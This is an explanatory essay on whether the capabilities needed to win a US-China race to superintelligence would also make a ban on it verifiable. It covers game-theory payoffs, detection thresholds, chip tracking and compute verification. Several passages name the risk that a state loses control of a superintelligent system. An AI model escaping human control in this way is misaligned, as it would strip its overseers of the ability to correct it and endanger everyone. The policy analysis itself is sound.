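# Why the capabilities required to win an AI race would also make cooperation feasible

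## What winning an AI race means and what an agreement would have to do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and no one has built it yet. Some strategists and AI developers expect that the first state to build it could dominate every other state. They describe the United States and China, home to the strongest AI companies, as rivals in a race towards it. Other writers want the two governments to agree not to race. The overlap claim is that the capabilities a state needs to win an AI race are the same ones that make an agreement to avoid it workable. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "winning" means and what the "agreement" has to achieve, and people use both terms loosely.

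### Why superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage

The case for racing starts from the idea of a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it is unwilling to risk losing a major American city, so the threat of nuclear retaliation deters even the stronger side. A technology that only gave one side a better army would not remove that threat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out the assumptions behind racing in order to argue against it. They conclude that ASI would be decisive only if it undermined the other side's ability to retaliate and raised military capability in a sudden leap. If the gains came gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects, or see the danger in time and use force or threats to stop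 the leader.

People usually expect a leap because AI systems can help with AI research. A system that is good at AI engineering helps to build one that is even better at it, and this cycle could speed up into an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also report fears that ASI could prevent a rival from retaliating, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

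Rendall and colleagues also report doubts that ASI could break a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived, and sceptics of rapid change add that even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production. No experiment can settle the matter. But the argument for racing requires both a sudden leap in capability and a broken deterrent, and if Fearon is right, the first state to reach ASI would gain a great deal but still face an armed rival. The fear of losing a deterrent could do harm even if it were mistaken. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government with that fear might be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

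### Who argues for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument explicitly in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, writing that ASI "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear ...". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as the most competent humans, is a lower bar than ASI, but many who favour racing expect it to lead quickly to ASI. Katzke and Futerman judged at the time that the dominant view in Washington was still the more modest one that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China.

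By 2026, President Donald Trump was talking about AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Washington is also trying to slow China down. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). None of this commits the United States to building ASI in particular, and Trump's slogan leaves open what winning would mean.

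Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance while stressing the need to control the risks. A race to superintelligence is better described as something the two states could slide into from a wider contest already under way.

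### Three meanings of winning

In the plainest sense, a state wins by **arriving first**, which means having ASI before its rival does. The Commission's recommendation to race to a capability and acquire it fits this sense. But arriving first may settle little. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and the Americans then lived with a nuclear-armed rival for the next four decades.

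A state can also win by **holding a lasting lead**, staying ahead year after year while its rival follows. The AI company Anthropic argues for this in its policy paper *2028* (2026), though it objects to the word "race" because it gives "the false impression that there is a finish line". Anthropic proposes tighter controls on chips and measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It argues that these could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the future Anthropic hopes for, China would still match the American models of 2028, but in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, which is a reason to read its forecast with some caution.

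For anyone who believes that ASI is decisive, delaying a rival may not be enough. Once the rival reaches ASI, even two years later, the leader may again face an opponent it cannot safely attack. **Containment** means keeping the rival from ever reaching a given level of AI capability. A state might attempt it before or after building ASI itself, by cutting off chips permanently, by sabotage, by threats or by war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this idea in a 2024 essay, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, in which he looked forward to "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Containment demands far more than a lead does, because the leader has to know, year after year, that its rival is not building AI at that level, and has to be able to stop it if it tries.

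The value of a lead depends on how quickly AI advances. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks, but could matter very little if that took ten years.

### How close the two countries are in late 2026

American developers are ahead, by several months on most estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026, about eight months behind. On an index of nine tests that Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, revised in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, against 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In December another Chinese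 model reached 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page, but American companies had also released newer models by then.

The size of the gap varies with the test and the month. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found the two countries' best models only 2.7% apart. In July an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world, prompting the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). ABC News noted that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model's hacking ability, which matters more to a military than most of what the indexes measure. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached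 step 28.5.

The gap may grow. Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, but people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that this could lengthen to at least a year if the company were cut off from all computing power abroad. These figures all describe models that outsiders can test, while a government trying to judge how close its rival was to ASI would care most about the systems the rival had not released.

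### Three kinds of agreement

Proposals for cooperation also differ. A **ban on ASI** would forbid every party from building it, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman argue for such an agreement, and they mention related ideas such as a global moratorium or a single ASI project run jointly by many states. A ban could still let American and Chinese companies sell ordinary AI models and compete for customers, and let the United States seek a general technological advantage. The parties would therefore have to define which AI is banned, and each would need verified non-development, which is justified confidence that another state is not building a specified kind of AI.

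A **limit on the pace of development** would let everyone continue, but more slowly. The parties might cap the computing power that a developer may use to train one model, and raise the cap on a yearly schedule. The leader could remain the leader. A state that exceeded the cap by a tenth would gain something without obviously breaking out of the agreement, so inspectors would have to measure how much computing power developers use as well as look for forbidden projects.

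**Rules on particular uses** would leave development alone and restrict what states do with the results. The standard example is a promise that humans, and never AI, will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given such assurances, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to them, citing the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, as a precedent. Such a rule could prevent a terrible accident, but it would not address the fear that a rival will reach ASI first, so it is much less relevant to the overlap claim than a ban is. A ban and containment are the closest match, because in both cases a state wants to know that its rival is not building ASI.

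### The working parts of an agreement

Arms control has its own vocabulary for how states find out about one another's conduct and what they do about it.

**Monitoring** is gathering information about a party's conduct. For example, analysts might photograph a large data centre from orbit every week and record how much heat it gives off.

**Verification** means judging from that information whether the party is keeping the rules. The same analysts might compare the heat with the number of chips the owner declared and conclude that the site is running far more. Verification can fail even when monitoring is excellent, because sharp pictures may fit an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. AI makes verification harder because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it is harder to count than planes and missiles.

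**National technical means** are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, used to monitor a rival without the rival's help. During the Cold War, the United States counted Soviet missile silos from space without visiting them.

**Enforcement** stops a violation or makes the violator lose more than it gains. For example, the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them could refuse to supply a violator until it dismantled a forbidden project.

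**Breakout time** is how long a party would take to acquire the forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. Suppose a state has stopped its ASI project but kept the data centres and the research team, so its breakout time is only five months. If the other parties would need six months to notice and respond, the agreement cannot protect them, even if the state had followed every rule until then.

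### Two ways to picture the choice

People who think a race is inevitable often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each is better off testifying whatever the other does, so both testify, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. In this view of the race, each government does better by building ASI whether or not its rival holds back, so both end up in a dangerous race that neither would have chosen. Good information about the rival does not help by itself, because a state that knew for certain that the other had stopped would have an ideal opportunity to pull ahead.

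In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but a hunter alone can catch only a hare. Each would desert only if he feared the other was about to, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Information does help here, because a hunter who can see the other at his post will want to stay at his own.

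Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma. A state close to building ASI might provoke a rival to attack first. If it succeeded, it might lose control of the ASI, or the few people in charge of it might gain power over everyone else in the country. A government that takes these dangers seriously would rather nobody build ASI than build it first, and would race only if it expected the other side to. They argue from the racers' own premise that ASI could overpower a nuclear-armed state, since losing control of a technology that powerful would be disastrous for the state that built it.

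This works for a government that shares their view of the risks. A government that was confident it could control ASI, and could finish building it before anyone attacked, might still prefer victory to mutual restraint. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its rival believed. The two governments could also have different preferences. If Beijing was willing to hold back as long as Washington did, but Washington wanted to win regardless, proof of Chinese compliance would not stop Washington from racing. Washington would hold back only if racing would do it more harm than good.

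## The argument that winning and cooperating need the same things

In May 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, published *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition*. In the essay he considers a question that had occupied him in that job: what happens next if the United States races to build powerful AI before China and manages to do so safely?

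Adler answers that the contest, unlike a footrace, doesn't end when one side finishes first. A state that builds powerful AI first still has a rival that is building it too. His example is nuclear command and control, the network through which leaders send orders to their nuclear forces. Suppose China had an AI that could disrupt the American network only occasionally, while the American AI could disrupt China's far more reliably. The United States would be well ahead but still in serious danger, so it would want China never to have such a system. China would want the same of the United States, which is why Adler calls the interest in containment mutual.

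Adler also thinks that the losing side must yield in a way the winner can verify. Otherwise, Washington could not be confident that China had stopped, and China might overtake it later, or rush to catch up and lose control of what it built. He calls the methods for confirming that another country is not building such AI "very understudied", and adds that they would also help two countries that wanted to slow or avoid the race. Even if the United States could outrun China, he doubts that it can count on a lead large enough to make China give up.

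Adler made the overlap claim in a reply to a reader's comment. He wanted people to notice that "the factors that'd be necessary for 'winning' would also support cooperation", which would make heading off the race more feasible than they might think. Or else, he added, winning is even harder than they think. He did not spell out the steps in between.

### What a winner would do with its lead

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), the essayist Gwern had already asked advocates of racing a similar question, namely what the United States would do with millions of AGIs if it alone had them for a year. Gwern supposes that the United States gets AGI a year before China, or two at most. Its success shows every other government that AGI is possible, and China declares a national emergency and starts a crash programme, helped by whatever it can imitate or steal.

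The leading country could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. Hacking and air strikes would be attempts to contain China by force. It could also buy China off by sharing or licensing the technology, though the two countries could perhaps have made a licensing deal before the race. Or it could do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10% before Chinese AGIs arrive and its lead ends.

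Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same thing once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project. By building the bomb anyway, they made sure that the Soviet Union would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow at once, which might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern makes a similar point about asking the AGIs for a way out, arguing that cleverer advisers do not help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work.

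This argument assumes that people have already thought of every kind of plan. An ASI might find one they have missed, such as a way to secretly disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone. But a government that races because it hopes for such a discovery is relying on a method that nobody can yet describe.

### The argument written out

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

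1. Winning means lasting containment. A state has won only when its rival will never reach the level of AI that could threaten it.
2. Lasting containment requires verification, intelligence superiority (knowing more about a rival's programme than it knows about one's own) and enforcement capacity.
3. An agreement not to build ASI requires the same abilities.
4. So any state that can win can also make an agreement work.

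Adler argues for the first premise and for the need to verify. The rest of the second premise is based on what containing a rival would involve. Suppose the United States had ASI and demanded that China stop its own project. American officials would have to tell whether China had really stopped. They would have to keep Chinese spies from copying the American system, while learning enough about Chinese research to know where to look for hidden projects. If they found one, they would have to be able to shut it down. They would have to do much the same things under a treaty banning ASI.

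The first two premises also imply that if nobody can check whether a rival has stopped, nobody can win securely. If China could hide a project from treaty inspectors, it could presumably hide one from a victorious United States too. The common objection to a treaty, that China would cheat and Washington would never find out, therefore applies to winning as well. This result does not depend on the third premise, so it holds even if an agreement turns out to need other things as well.

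Chris McGuire makes the objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), arguing that China is very unlikely to accept real limits at present and that any agreement it did sign "would be impossible to verify". McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Calling verification "impossible" could mean that no amount of access would reveal a hidden project, in which case the winner of a race could not find one either. Or it could mean that China would not grant the access. A state that had overcome China's nuclear deterrent would not need China's permission. It could send inspectors wherever it liked, or destroy every large data centre without finding out what was inside. In that case a conqueror might be able to verify what an equal could not, and the contrapositive would not count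 against an advocate of racing who was prepared to coerce China. McGuire seems to be thinking more of China's incentives than of any limit on what inspectors could detect, since he expects an agreement to become workable once the American lead has grown.

Another worry is that AI may be too widespread for anyone to contain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the technology as "too diffuse and fast-moving to contain" and says that leads on benchmarks change hands every month. If that is right, premise 1 implies that no one can win, but a ban on ASI would be hard to enforce for the same reason. The worry is more convincing for ideas and software, which spread easily, than for the chips and data centres needed for the largest projects.

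### Whether a lasting lead would be enough

Many people who want the United States to win would reject premise 1. They would be content to stay a year or two ahead, as Anthropic hopes to, and do not need China to stop forever. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives them some support. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. If turning AI into power is slow and difficult, the country that does it better could stay stronger even if its rival had similar models.

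Adler's example of nuclear command and control is a problem for this view, because the danger depends on what China's AI can do, no matter how much better the American one is. The natural reply is that the leader sees each dangerous capability first and can prepare defences before the follower catches up. A lead is then enough if it lasts longer than the defences take to build.

The lead may not last that long. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined this problem in an August 2026 report on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models, and IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy equally capable models by the end of the year. That left the United States about four months to prepare. IFP suggests, among other measures, a national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software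 with the help of AI, which would take three years. Biological weapons seem even harder to defend against. Attackers mainly lack information, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, protective equipment and changes to buildings. Even a two-year lead might not be enough time to put those defences in place.

IFP wants the United States to extend its lead because staying ahead gives it more time. But for some dangers, the leader would need either a much longer lead or a way to stop the follower from reaching the same capabilities. Adler recommends making the world less vulnerable to powerful AI, which would lower the stakes for both countries, but nobody knows how long it would take to protect, for example, a nuclear command network against an ASI.

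A government that is content with a lead also has a weaker case for racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind that case: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who gets that power, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Without the assumption about domination, they point out, losing is much less frightening, because the winner cannot crush the losers, who may eventually catch up. A government that drops this assumption can settle for a lead, but it has less reason to accept the dangers of a race. If it keeps the assumption, it has to contain its rival before its lead runs out.

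In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI and on keeping its options open afterwards, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. The claim that winning and cooperating need the same capabilities is of little use to anyone who takes this view.

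So premise 1 is convincing to people who believe ASI would be decisive, and they have the strongest reason to race. A government that only wants to stay ahead needs a good estimate of how far behind its rival is and some way to slow that rival, such as export controls. It does not need proof that the rival has stopped, so its success would be much weaker evidence about whether a ban could work.

### Katzke and Futerman's route to a similar conclusion

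Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the two countries could cooperate, but they argue from what states would want, while Adler argues from what a winner would be able to do. They grant the racing advocates' claim that ASI would be decisive, and assume that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. They then examine what a state would have to get through to win.

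It would first have to avoid a war, and they see only three ways of doing so:

- **Its rivals might not have realised what ASI means.** But then they would not be racing, and there would be no need to race them.
- **It might keep the project secret.** This is unlikely, because rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- **A rival might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race itself.** But then the race would be dangerously close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

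Better security would not solve the problem. It could stop spies from stealing the leader's research and helping the rival keep up, but the rival would then have more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of its ASI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is to lose control, but they argue that the sudden leap that would make ASI decisive would also leave very little time to replace control methods that stopped working. Even a state that kept control might fall under the power of the few people in charge, and racing in secret would give the public little chance to prevent this.

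Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with invented numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and puts the chance of losing control at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers just as bad. So it goes ahead, even though the result could be human extinction. But if it could check on China well enough to bring the 20% below 10%, it would do better to wait, so verification does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman also expect an agreement to need little enforcement, since rational governments that understood the dangers would not want to break it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, offers some support from game theory, finding that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

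The two arguments fail in different circumstances. Katzke and Futerman will not persuade a government that is certain it can control ASI, but that government will still have to work out how to keep China from building ASI afterwards. A government that fears ASI as much as they do may still race if it cannot tell what China is doing. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to want an agreement, and Adler's argument, if it works, shows that a state strong enough to win would have the means to uphold one.

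### Four gaps in the argument

Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Under premises 2 and 3, winning and cooperating require the same abilities, but the conclusion follows only if those abilities are also sufficient for an agreement. That is doubtful, because an agreement also needs assurance, which is a believable promise that a party that complies will not be harmed anyway. A winner imposing its will does not need this assurance. The parties must also agree on what to ban.

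In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a strategy paper from the think tank RAND that treats three questions separately: whether humans can cooperate to restrain AI development, whether one actor can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme. If these questions are independent, the United States might be able to dominate China but unable to reach a workable agreement with it.

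Another gap is that a winner's abilities can be one-sided. To win, the United States has to be able to see into China's programme, but China does not have to be able to see into the American one. Under an agreement, each would need to know enough about the other to check its compliance. Intelligence superiority is therefore the weakest item in premise 3, because only one side can have it.

A state may also be able to make an agreement work but not want to. Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues have proposed "Plan A", an agreement that would begin with the United States and China. They consider verification feasible, but they put the chance that anything like the plan will happen at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

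The last gap is that a state might gain the abilities it needs only by building ASI, and by then it is too late for an agreement not to build it.

### Powers that may arrive too late

Suppose that containment becomes possible only with ASI, which can break a rival's codes, find its hidden data centres and disable them without firing a shot. No state would then have these capabilities while a ban on ASI was still worth signing. The conclusion that whoever can win can make an agreement work would be true only after a state had won, which is too late to help states agree on a ban.

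The winner could still propose an agreement, but under it China would promise never to build ASI while the United States kept the ASI it had. In practice, this would be containment that China had agreed to. It would also come after the two countries had run the risks of war and of losing control that a ban was supposed to prevent.

McGuire offers a way around this problem, because he expects the useful capabilities to arrive before ASI. He would tighten export controls, widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and then negotiate. By then, he argues, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and welcome even modest limits on it. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear "detection and reprisal by Washington, enabled by its superior AI models". This is close to the overlap claim, since the lead that helps the United States win would also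 make the agreement enforceable. McGuire disagrees with advocates of early talks mainly about when to negotiate.

His plan needs time, however, because a lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. Going from an eight-month lead to 18 months would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. McGuire was writing in May 2026, so even if Chinese AI had stopped improving that day, a 24-month lead could not have arrived before September 2027. If Chinese developers instead covered six months' worth of earlier American progress each year, it would arrive in early 2029. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. If that sets off an intelligence explosion, there may be very little time between having enough leverage to negotiate and having ASI. If progress stays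 gradual, McGuire's order of events is much easier to defend.

The other reply to the timing objection is that some of the necessary capabilities already exist. Training the most advanced AI takes many chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. It also argues that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power by methods that require neither ASI nor China's permission: satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. The agencies already track the material for nuclear weapons in much the same way.

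The United States also has some power to enforce. IFP estimates that it has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and can produce 50 to 100 times as much. The first ratio is lower because so much computing power gets through the export controls. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand, and IFP noted in August that such access was legal. The controls have so far slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them.

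Both sides can use sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If they are right that rivals can already make this threat, even the state that is behind has some ability to enforce a ban before anyone has built ASI.

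Stopping a rival from getting ASI may also be easier under an early agreement than after one side has won the race. While nobody has ASI, inspectors are looking for a very large project that is still under way. Once the United States had built an ASI, China could try to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and skip most of the work. IFP says that AI companies cannot currently prevent a capable state from stealing weights. The ASI could help the United States guard its weights, but China would need to copy them only once.

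Governments lack a way to check on AI without heavy-handed measures. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use their chips. Without that technology, a reliable international agreement today would probably depend on mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Governments might accept such measures for a ban on ASI if they were frightened enough, but they would be a poor way to enforce a limit on the pace of development, which is meant to let most work continue. Better tools could take years to build. The RAND paper that Clark summarises recommends starting on them now, along with better visibility into computing power at home and abroad, while it is still unclear which strategy the United States will need.

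## How certain verification must be, and what can be checked in AI development

An agreement can be worth keeping even if verification is imperfect. How good verification must be depends on what each government thinks it would gain by cheating and lose if the other side cheated. When simple game theory is used to put numbers on these judgements, the confidence a government needs in its rival ranges from slight to nearly certain, depending on the assumptions.

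### How much trust cooperation requires

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a table of payoffs. Each state either cooperates by not building ASI or defects by building it. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

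Katzke and Futerman's printed table has the 0 and the 2 swapped, apparently by mistake. With their numbers, a state facing a defector would get 2 for cooperating and only 1 for defecting, so it would always cooperate and there would be no dilemma. But they write that a state should defect if the other one does, so the table above follows their text.

Let p be the probability, as the United States estimates it, that China is cooperating. The United States can expect a payoff of 10p if it cooperates and 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, if it defects. Cooperating is therefore better when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, the United States should cooperate even if it thinks China is seven times as likely to be defecting as cooperating.

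This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that verification could be far from perfect, but the result depends heavily on scoring the outcome where the United States holds back while China builds ASI as 0, only one point worse than a race. Yet they also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to it. If that outcome is worth −90 instead, the United States needs to be 92% sure that China will cooperate before it does so itself. If a race is also worth −80, nearly as bad as defeat, because it may well end in war or loss of control, the threshold drops to 56%. A large part of the disagreement about verification is therefore about how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one.

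### How likely a cheater must be to get caught

In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state gets 10 if both cooperate but only 2 if it alone defects, so neither wants to cheat. Verification only has to reassure each side that the other is cooperating. A government that is confident it can control ASI has different payoffs, so verification also has to deter it from cheating.

Suppose that complying with an agreement is worth R, cheating without getting caught is worth T, and getting caught is worth P. If d is the probability of getting caught, a cheater can expect (1 − d)T + dP. A government whose only concern is its own payoff will comply when this is no more than R, which means when

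d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 6 and P = 2, inspectors need to catch a cheater half the time if successful cheating is worth 10, and 96% of the time if it is worth 100. An advocate of racing who believes ASI would be decisive therefore has a good reason to demand stricter verification for a treaty on ASI than for one on, say, tank numbers.

The same belief makes losing control of ASI more frightening. Suppose a controlled ASI is worth 100 to the cheater and an uncontrolled one is worth −200. If q is the probability of losing control, undetected cheating has an expected value of 100(1 − q) − 200q, or 100 − 300q.

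| Chance of losing control (q) | Value of undetected cheating (T) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96% |
| 10% | 70 | 94% |
| 20% | 40 | 89% |
| 30% | 10 | 50% |
| 33.3% | 0 | none |

The required level barely falls at first as q rises, then drops steeply, reaching zero at a q of about 31%, where successful cheating is worth no more than complying. A government that thinks the risk is 10% or 20% is still strongly tempted to cheat, so inspectors must be nearly as good as if it thought there was no risk. The relevant risk is the would-be cheater's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

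A cheater counts as "caught" only if the violation is detected before they finish, so a short breakout time lowers d even if the violation is eventually discovered. P depends on how the other parties respond to a violator. If they could make getting caught worth −94 instead of 2, the 96% in the first row would fall to 48%.

A similar calculation applies to Katzke and Futerman's example of a state on the verge of ASI, which faces a 10% risk of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20% risk that its rival builds ASI if it waits. To make that state wait, verification would have to cut the second risk below the first. If inspectors could find and stop a Chinese project with probability d, the remaining risk would be 20% × (1 − d), which is below 10% once d is above 50%. A government that believed its own project was safer would insist on better inspections. If it put its risk of losing control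 at 2%, d would have to be above 90%.

A system that catches nearly every cheater is also likely to accuse some innocent states. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors would raise an alarm in 96% of the years when it cheats and 5% of the years when it complies. Only about 28% of their alarms would then be real. Governments would need ways to respond to an alarm without abandoning the agreement, such as asking for an explanation, looking more closely at one site or requiring a data centre to pause.

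### Four things inspectors have to check

All these probabilities are invented, because nobody has tried to hide a large AI project from treaty inspectors. The best guide to what inspectors might achieve is a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers rules on "large-scale" AI, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would declare its large collections of chips and what it used them for, and inspectors would then have to check four things:

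- that the declared work is what the chips really did
- that this work obeys the rules
- that known data centres are not also doing undeclared work
- that there are no hidden data centres.

A cheater will choose the method of cheating that inspectors are worst at detecting. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, a rational cheater will hide a data centre, and the detection rate for the whole system will be roughly 40%. Improving the checks on declared sites would then do nothing to deter cheating.

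Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four jobs. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, which either intercept data passing between chips or take physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. Layers can back each other up, so three independent layers that each caught 60% of violations would together catch about 94%. But the layers are not entirely independent, because a project run by a few dozen loyal people could escape whistleblowers, interviews and human spies at once.

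Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that a cheater could probably evade the layers based on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. The layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also reports that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

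### Finding data centres and counting chips

States can already look for large data centres. Satellites can spot construction on that scale, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival would learn nothing from the pictures that it could not already find out. Suppliers' records and news reports can help too.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, disguise it as another kind of building, or split the work among many smaller sites. But hiding a data centre can increase the risk of a leak. Few companies know how to build one underwater, for example, so the state would have to bring in outsiders who might talk. A more basic limit is that a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

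Tracking chips would make hidden sites harder to supply. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps using cameras and identity marks that are hard to fake. They could exempt people who own only a few chips. The samples could be small. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the state moved only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one missing.

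No such register exists for the world's AI chips. Companies have already sold millions, which inspectors would have to trace. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never registered, either because they were smuggled or because a factory secretly made more than it declared. The parties would therefore need to watch the chip factories, including China's own.

### Checking what the chips are doing

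Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, and one way is to repeat part of the training. A developer would hand over its training data, its code, and copies of the model saved at different points in training. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches. If the declared data and code produced the model, the results should approximately match the saved copies. A developer might still fabricate a training history that passes the test, and researchers do not yet have a complete set of checks against this.

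Repeating the declared work does not show whether the chips did anything else. To check that, inspectors could measure the chips' power use. Secret work would either make the declared work seem unusually slow or make the chips use more power than the declared work needed. But if inspectors can account for computing power only to within 5%, a site with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000. Devices that intercept data between chips could be more precise, but the best versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Inspectors might also need one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

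The inspected state will want to know that this equipment is not stealing its models. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines simple verification devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and run the computers at the separate site, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves it, so little more than a verdict gets out. The parts of such a system are still under development. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building verification tools but needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

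Security features inside the chips could make much of this unnecessary. A chip could start up only with approved software and sign a record of each job, which an inspector could read without seeing the model. Some chips could also block forbidden work. Chips with simpler versions of these features are already on sale, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

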